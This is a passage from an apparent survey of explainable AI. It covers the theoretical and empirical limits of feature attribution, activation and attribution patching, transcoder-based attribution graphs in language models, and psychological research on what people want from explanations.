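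The theorem extends this to many features. It applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Here "linear" means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within a limited range around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
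- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with any behaviour of interest inside the range and straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A user might apply a rule to the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The rule has a worst-case success rate among models whose output rises, and another among models whose output falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output depends on the feature at all within the range.

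Like the theorem about feature visualisation, this result concerns the worst case, and attributions may be much more reliable for trained networks than for the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. They first consider a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. This result concerns the average case, and it holds even though the models are far too simple to satisfy the second assumption.

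They also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of tables (such as credit approvals and the ages of abalone) and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and tested 20 examples on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

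The image results are the least worrying because each feature was a single pixel, and few users care about the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter, which may be tiny. The results for tables matter more because people do want to know the effect of a slight change in income or blood pressure. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

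Despite the theorem, all these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. For a sufficiently small change in a feature, the gradient always correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to that feature, but complete and linear methods can still fail because their scores depend on the distant baseline. The theorem also doesn't contradict completeness. A score of 1 for the function g correctly accounts for the difference between its outputs at 0 and 2, and is wrong only when someone uses it to predict the output at 2.1.

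A user can also skip attribution and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than the input. If changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs give at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect, and the test produces no false alarms. Their formula gives five runs for a single pixel. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method works for testing a specific suspicion but not for exploring a whole photograph.

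Correlated features can also make attributions unstable. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. In its experiments, when the two features had equal effects, SHAP's ranking of them flipped about half the time. Accounting for the correlation when computing the Shapley values did not help. This instability is a problem for a scientist who wants to learn from one model which feature matters in the world. An explanation of that particular model can still be correct, since the models really do differ.

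### When measures of faithfulness disagree

A developer who wants the most faithful explanation must first choose a measure of faithfulness, and that choice can determine which explanation scores best. As described earlier, Shanklin and colleagues proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure can contradict one another. They also expressed eight measures in a common form, which groups pixel flipping with comprehensiveness. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

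They advise evaluators to report the choices built into a measure, such as which altered inputs it uses, and to justify each choice by the purpose of the explanation.

They apply this advice to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in a notice, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an ideal customer. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but the researchers' example used a much stronger applicant.

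The choice of Shapley values is harder to justify. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

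Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both. Correcting one of them would change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the methods, but they ask any lender who uses Shapley values to explain why dividing the score this way is the right basis for choosing which reasons to show an applicant.

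## Attributing an output to parts inside the network

The attributions described so far divide an output among parts of the input. That may be enough for a loan applicant, but it doesn't show how the network got from the input to the output. A language model given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" may answer "Austin". A heat map over the prompt could show that "Dallas" affected the answer, but not whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the link between the two cities. Researchers have therefore begun to score hidden parts of the network as well, mostly in language models.

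These models are usually transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, and each MLP is a block of ordinary units that works on one token at a time. At each token, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. An attribution can score a head, a unit or a whole block.

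### Swapping one activation between two runs

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Dallas prompt and the same prompt with "Oakland", for which the right answer is "Sacramento". They run the model on both and store the activations. They then run the Oakland prompt again, but give one component the activation it had in the Dallas run and let the later layers recompute:

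effect = M(a′) − M(a)

M is a score the researchers choose, here the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". The component's activation is a in the Oakland run and a′ in the Dallas run. If M rises, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) traces the method to work by Vig and colleagues in 2020.

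The choice of the second prompt matters as much as the choice of baseline does in pixel attribution. If both prompts ask for a capital, a component that detects this request has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, even though the answer depends on it.

Activation patching also needs a separate run for each component and each pair of prompts, and a large model can have billions of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

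estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Attribution patching applies gradient times input to a hidden activation, but replaces the input with the difference in that activation between two runs. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate of the effect of patching every component.

### How far off the estimate can be

The function that defeated gradient times input causes trouble here too. Suppose that the score depends on one component's activation as follows:

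M(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

Patching moves a from 0.5 to 2, which raises M from 0.5 to 1, so the true effect is 0.5. The estimate depends on where the gradient is taken:

| Gradient | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At a = 0.5 | 1.5 × 1 | 1.5 |
| At a = 2 | 1.5 × 0 | 0 |
| Halfway, at a = 1.25 | 1.5 × 0 | 0 |
| Averaged along the path | 1.5 × ⅓ | 0.5 |

The average is right because the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. Averaging gradients along the path in this way is integrated gradients applied to a hidden activation. Using only the gradient at the halfway point takes less compute, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that it came close to the true effect in its tests, but here that gradient is 0.

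Errors like these are common in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with the true effects of patching connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large. For one connection with a badly overestimated effect, the score levelled off along the path, as in the first row of the table. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between estimated and true effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. When a direction in the instructions was changed, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

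Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, not to the patched component's own nonlinear function. Their correction adds a term for how fast the gradient itself changes:

corrected estimate = δ · g + ½ · δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A more expensive version divides the path into five steps and corrects each one. Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

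| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

In the first task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Five steps reduced the error a great deal in every model except Pythia, where a single correction overshot badly. The gains were smaller on factual recall, where five steps removed between a fifth and a quarter of the error in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and less than a tenth in the other three models. In Gemma-2-2B, averaging ten gradients along the path left almost exactly the same error as five corrected steps, about 41%. Both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows,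 so the matching errors are weak evidence that something besides curvature contributes to the error.

The correction also assumes a smooth function. In the example above, the gradient is constant on either side of the bend, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 1.5. Five steps reduce it to 0.6.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors for many components have the same sign. Their program patches a small sample of components, finds the median error and shifts all the other estimates by that amount. It then uses its remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using every measurement on the components with the largest estimates, and the approach worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.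 Errors also recur from one prompt to the next, and using earlier prompts to correct the estimate of a component's average effect on factual recall reduced the error by 75% to 79%.

### Replacing units with learned features

Even an exact effect is hard to interpret if the component is a unit that responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. Its encoder computes the features f from the layer's activations x, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the features:

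f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b)

x̂ = W_dec · f

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity, which keeps most features at zero:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

An earlier example had two units that represented a cat as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and lettering as (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder with features only for cats and cars can rebuild the lettering by activating both at 0.7, for a total activity of 1.4. If it has a third feature in the direction (0.7, 0.7), that feature alone can rebuild the lettering with an activity of about 1. The penalty favours the second solution, so training tends to give lettering its own feature.

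Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that this does not establish what the feature contributes to the output. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the output. They can *ablate* the feature, which usually means setting its activation to zero, or *steer* with it, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. Steering with the same feature can have different effects on different prompts, and sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

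### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and, eventually, the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the best-known method for building these graphs. It uses transcoders instead of ordinary sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the model, whereas a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

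Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders, with up to 30 million features, for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives the *replacement model*. The 18-layer model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

A *local replacement model*, built for a single prompt, matches the original model's output exactly, but only on that prompt. At every token and layer, it adds an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's. It also keeps the attention patterns, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations, fixed at their values from the original run.

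With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus contributions from the tokens and error terms. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is one term of that sum:

edge from s to t = aₛ · wₛₜ

The weight wₛₜ is the gradient of t's input with respect to s's activation aₛ. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is again gradient times input, but the function is linear, so the gradient is the same everywhere and the edges add up exactly to the target's input. Fixing parts of the model turns the problem of saturation into the question of whether the fixed model behaves like the real one.

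Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program prunes it to about a tenth of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) begins with the Dallas prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes correctly. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

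To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

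They also inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". For places that were not American states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly to change the answer.

The swap shows that the model can use a state's features to choose a capital, but strongly activated California features might produce "Sacramento" in many prompts about capitals. The inhibition results are therefore needed as evidence that the model connected Dallas with Texas in its original answer. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which makes the tests more convincing. However, some agreement between feature changes and the graph is guaranteed, because the procedure fixes activations at their altered values in the layers before a chosen point. Lindsey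 and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs showed only a small part of what the model was doing.

The largest gap in these graphs is attention. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to the tokens after "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues,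 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

Error terms are another gap, because they influence the output but nobody can interpret them. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens instead of ending at an error term. In one example it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for single-layer transcoders. The *completeness score*, which gives partial credit, was about 0.8 for both. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malicious code with odd spelling and capitals, the model refused. They could not trace the refusal to its source, because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

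Changing the model can also make its transcoder less accurate. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited single facts in a model and kept the old transcoder. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on related prompts. The completeness score fell by just about 0.06, so someone checking that score alone could miss most of the loss of accuracy.

Graphs normally show only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. The model may invent a fact about an unfamiliar person because something switched off a feature that should have been on, and the graph will not show that feature unless a researcher adds it.

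The labels can also make the transcoder's features seem broader than they are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A single step labelled "say 'during'" in a simplified graph may be many narrower features that a person has grouped together.

Finally, the replacement model may reach the same output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the original and the local replacement model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over subsequent layers. They also ablated features in the original model and found that the size of the effect on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. The graph is therefore useful for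 choosing which experiments to run, but the experiments are still needed.

### Tests of attribution on learned features

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared two ways of choosing which features to change. Researchers often choose features whose activations vary with a behaviour, but they can also use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing each feature. In one example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. The gradient-based estimates were close to the measured effects in both cases.

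Across four language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the score in 91% to 97% of cases where ablation had any effect. Predictions from a regression on the feature's activation were right in 17% to 35% of cases. The regression was right less than half the time partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It often predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens, because it did not use those tokens. For steering, the gradient's estimates were almost exact for small changes and usually had the right direction for changes as large as the feature's highest natural activation. At five times that size, most estimates were off by more than half.

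The difference between patterns and weights, which Haufe and colleagues described for brain recordings, explains part of the gap between association and effect. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output copies the second. A regression on the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but steering the first alone does not change the output.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained small classifiers to judge from GPT-2's features whether a film review was positive, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. They then steered 116 features one at a time and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well with one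 another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their scores correlated only weakly with the size of the steering effects (0.20 to 0.28), and the correlations with the direction of the effects did not differ reliably from zero.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because they explained different functions. Guo and colleagues took the gradient through the same language model whose output they then measured. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed scores that explain the added classifier, but their steering changed GPT-2 itself. A classifier can use information that GPT-2 does not use when choosing its next word, so even a perfect explanation of the classifier could fail this test. The result is weak evidence against SHAP itself, but a good reason not to use a classifier's attributions to explain the model underneath. It also shows that agreement among methods is poor evidence that any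 of them is right about the model.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence. In 79% of cases, SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation had not. When they instead deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect.

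The choice of faithfulness measure also matters inside the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores by intervening on components during training. The training can either keep the top-ranked components and alter the rest, much like a test of sufficiency, or alter the top-ranked ones, as in a test of comprehensiveness. Each version did better on the measure that matched its training.

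### The cost of checking

Anthropic has released its graph-building tools as open-source software, and others have extended the approach beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes both images and text, although people still derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1, which generates images. It checks the predicted influences by ablating features in the original model, because a graph can accurately describe the replacement model but not the original.

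These checks take a lot of work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats a graph as a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it, and argues that this kind of work does not scale. It mainly criticises newer methods that describe a model's internal state in words without such experiments. The objection about scale is strongest against plans to explain every output of a large model. A researcher with a narrower question can use attributions that take little compute to choose a few components, then patch those. Zhang and Wang's method works this way, flagging the estimates most likely to be wrong. In one test on GPT-2, correcting only the flagged estimates gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, using 28% of the compute.

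Another response is to build the features into the model during training. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues trained with masked words, has a layer of concepts just before its output, including more than 33,000 that its makers had named and labelled in the training text. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from a remainder that the named concepts do not cover, so there is no need to estimate this last step with a gradient or a replacement model. The sum does not explain how the rest of the network, still a large transformer, computes which concepts are present.

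## What people want from an explanation

An attribution can be faithful and still not answer a person's question. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "cat" may want to know why it did not choose "dog", and a heat map of the evidence for "cat" does not explain that. Miller makes this criticism in his survey of research on human explanation, from which he draws four main conclusions: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect to hear a few causes rather than all of them, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and treat explaining as a kind of conversation.

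### Why one thing rather than another

Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving it closed, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In *Explainable AI*, a short companion to the survey, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) give an example in which the foil involves a different person. If Mr Jones opened a window although Ms Smith was sitting closer to it, the question may be why he opened it and she didn't, and the heat doesn't explain that either.

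A good answer therefore cites a cause that the fact has and the foil lacks. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one need only say that the animal has six legs and not eight. Flies and beetles both have six legs, so to explain why it labelled one picture "fly" and another "beetle", one can say that the fly has five eyes and the beetle two. A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes because the answer need not cover everything the program checks.

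Some of the evidence that explanations are contrastive is experimental. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. The first group mentioned more features, while the second focused on the features that distinguished the categories. Lim and Dey found that software users often asked "Why not …?" questions. However, Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some why-questions have no foil, or implied alternative, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that answering these questions requires an unbroken chain of causes.

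### A few causes, not always the likeliest

Even a simple event has more causes than people want to hear. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a story about Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car. The story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, including the drugs that the truck's teenage driver had taken. In one version, Mr Jones had driven home by an unusual route. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. When participants completed a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to undo the unusual route in the first version and the early departure in the second. Participants who imagined themselves as relatives of the driver undid something the driver had done more often than those who imagined themselves as relatives of Mr Jones.

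The preference for abnormal causes also explains why "faulty seals" is a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion in 1986 than "oxygen in the atmosphere". Both were necessary for the explosion, but oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour deliberate actions. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road and varied where the water had come from. Participants rated the explanation highest when someone had sprayed the road on purpose, lower when someone had spilled water by accident, and lowest when the water had come from a storm.

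People tend to prefer an explanation with a single cause, even when a combination of causes is somewhat more likely. Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had weight gain, tiredness and nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to a combination of three separate causes, one for each symptom. That could be good reasoning, because three things rarely happen at once. Tania Lombrozo therefore told participants in a similar experiment how common each disease was. Their preference for a single cause was weaker but did not disappear, and they chose the combination only when it was much more likely.

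Probabilities themselves also make weak explanations. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and is told that most of the class got about 50%. She learns that her mark is typical, but not what caused it. Miller accepts that a good explanation should be true, but he argues that an explanation can be true, or even the most probable one, without being good.

### Explaining as conversation

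The psychologist Denis Hilton argues that an explanation should close a gap in the listener's knowledge, so its quality depends on what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Participants explained the assault to a partner. Some believed the partner already knew about George, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. They tended to choose a cause their partner had not yet heard.

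Listeners assume that whatever they are told is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant details about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details were a random selection. Miller concludes that showing someone a long chain of causes can weaken the impression made by the important ones. A heat map that faintly colours half the photograph could likewise weaken the impression made by the important regions.

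### Attribution without explanation

In social psychology, "attribution" refers instead to the causes that people perceive behind behaviour, whether or not they are the real ones. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. These attributions are informative only about the viewers, whereas the attributions in a saliency map are supposed to be informative about the network.

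Miller uses a third term, causal attribution, for identifying an event's causes, and he argues that this is only one part of explaining it. The explainer must also choose the causes that are relevant to the question and convey them to a particular person. A saliency map for the cat on the sofa leaves both tasks to the viewer. It gives every pixel the same score whether she expected "dog" or "fox", and whether or not she already knows that the network relies on ears. She also can't learn from the map what it is about the ears that matters.

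Miller adds that finding the causes is the easiest part of explaining many AI systems, because their designers understand those causes well. This is a fair claim about programs that follow explicit rules, but not about deep networks. The methods described so far often disagree about what causes a network's output, and an explanation based on a wrong attribution is useless even if it is contrastive and well selected.

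Miller and colleagues went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop to check how far explainable AI neglects this research. Of the list's 17 papers on explainable AI, only one based its method on findings from the social sciences. Fourteen had something to evaluate, and four of those used data from experiments on people. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is tiny, but other researchers had compiled the list, so they could not have picked papers to suit their own argument.

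### Attributing the difference between two classes

Attribution methods can answer a contrastive question if they explain the difference between two class scores instead of one score. Suppose a simple network has two features, fur and pointed ears, and computes:

cat score = 3 × fur + 2 × ears

dog score = 3 × fur − 1 × ears

For an animal with fur = 1 and ears = 1, the scores are 5 and 2. With a baseline of zero, the attribution for "cat" is (3, 2), so fur seems to matter most. But fur raises the score for "dog" by just as much. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the function to explain:

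cat score − dog score = 0 × fur + 3 × ears

The attribution for "cat rather than dog" is therefore (0, 3), so the ears account for the whole difference between the two scores. If the network converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, a difference of 3 means that it assigns "cat" e³, or about 20, times the probability of "dog". The attribution depends on the foil. If the weights for "goldfish" are (−3, 0), the attribution for "cat rather than goldfish" is (6, 2), and fur is the main reason.

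The same approach works in a deep network. For gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, a program can compute the scores for each class and subtract them, because these methods are linear. For Grad-CAM, it has to subtract before the final rectifier. Showing someone the two maps side by side is less helpful, because she then has to subtract them by eye. Miller noticed a similar problem in earlier AI systems, which often accepted contrastive questions but responded with two complete explanations. Researchers already use such contrasts to study language models, as in the patching experiment with Dallas and Oakland.

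A contrastive attribution needs both a foil, which is an alternative *output* such as "dog", and a baseline, which is an alternative *input* such as a black image. It also has the faults of the method that produces it. If a propagation rule ignores the later layers, its maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly the same, and subtracting one from the other cannot recover the difference between the classes.

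The other route is to look for a counterfactual input, a slightly altered version of the original that produces a different output. In the example, removing the ears ties the scores at 3, while removing the fur leaves "cat" ahead by the same margin. This kind of explanation suits a rejected loan applicant, who can see what would have to change. It is harder to use with photographs. The smallest change that turns "cat" into "dog" often produces an adversarial example, so the search needs an image prior.

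### Whether heat maps help people predict or correct a model

One way to test whether an explanation helps someone is to ask them to predict the model's behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and predict how it would change if the input were altered. The experiments in which people used feature visualisations to predict a unit's response were similar. Other studies test whether people make better decisions with the model's help, including whether they notice its mistakes.

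*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, of which 47 compared people who saw the maps with people who did not. Of these, 55% found a benefit, 30% found that the maps made performance worse, and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a study could find different results under different conditions. They don't reflect how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

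The effects depended heavily on the task. When people had to judge the model, for example by predicting its output, the maps usually helped only if the model was wrong. People who had to classify the image themselves with the model's help usually benefited from the maps only if the model was right. This is probably because a map can expose an error by highlighting the wrong object, but someone trying to identify the object may just look at what the map highlights. Müller describes a medical study in which heat maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

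Three of the best-known studies gave discouraging results:

- In *HIVE* (2022), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, the maps helped only when the model's prediction was correct. Müller cites it as a case in which people's trust increased but their collaboration with the model did not improve.
- Giang Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that the maps did not make people more accurate at classifying images. Computed measures of a map's quality also failed to predict how well people and the model did together.
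- Colin and colleagues (2022) let people learn from saliency maps and then predict the model's output for new images. Maps with better faithfulness scores did not consistently lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they went with worse ones.

These results are hard to interpret because people can recognise most objects in photographs without a map. The maps that researchers compared also differed in more than faithfulness, for instance in how cluttered they looked. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without these problems, in which 200 people looked at wandering curves, each with an extra peak or valley hidden in it. A simulated AI put curves with the extra peak in class A and curves with the extra valley in class B. A heat map marked where the extra feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants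 still had to work out the rule.

Each participant made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The four groups saw maps that differed only in how much of the highlighted region overlapped the true one:

| Overlap | Correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

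Guessing would give 50%. The drop in performance between 100% and 85% overlap was too uncertain to count as a real effect, but performance was clearly worse at 70% and hardly changed below that. Faithfulness therefore mattered, though its effect was not smooth, and it was far from sufficient. Even with perfect maps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, and 11 of those 23 could not state the rule.

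The experiment had no group without a heat map, so it cannot show whether the poor maps were useless or misleading. It also used no real network, and the errors of a real attribution method may not look like a highlighted region shifted sideways. But it does show that a high faithfulness score is not evidence that people will understand the model.

### Explanations as an aid to decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on many kinds of classification task, including some without images. In a comparison with 4,589 participants, people given an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people given no help. Most of that advantage came from the prediction. In a comparison with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the AI's predictions improved performance only slightly. Studies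 with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that put the benefit of adding explanations at only 0.07 standard deviations.

A small average effect can hide large differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI helped people to judge texts. All three kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy when they had to decide whether a text was deceptive. Explanations hardly helped when people had to decide whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that people could not see for themselves. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, to find out what they are missing. This is close to Hilton's idea that an explanation should fill a gap in the listener's knowledge.

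Explanations have also clearly improved people's accuracy in some experiments. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that they significantly improved accuracy in a medical experiment with 50 images, even after adjusting for the participants' experience, computer skills and speed. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judging the fat content of food were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with an AI's recommendations and 74% when the recommendations came with explanations.

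If foils matter as much as Miller believes, counterfactual explanations should help people more than heat maps do. Haag compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference in how much they helped. This is weak evidence against Miller, since a counterfactual answers a person's question only if it uses the foil she had in mind. Müller found that saliency maps did worse than extended maps or other kinds of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them. However, about half of the publications in that review reported user studies of their own new methods, which may have favoured the newer methods.

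### What people like and what is true

A method that gives people the explanations they like may give them false ones. Miller suggests that a convincing explanation may be better than one that is more likely to be true if the aim is to win someone's trust. That advice is dangerous when the person is relying on the explanation to decide whether the model deserves trust. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment on image classification in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the system's accuracy. A faithful map of an accurate but unusual network could have the same effect, and a developer could avoid this by showing a more plausible but less faithful map.

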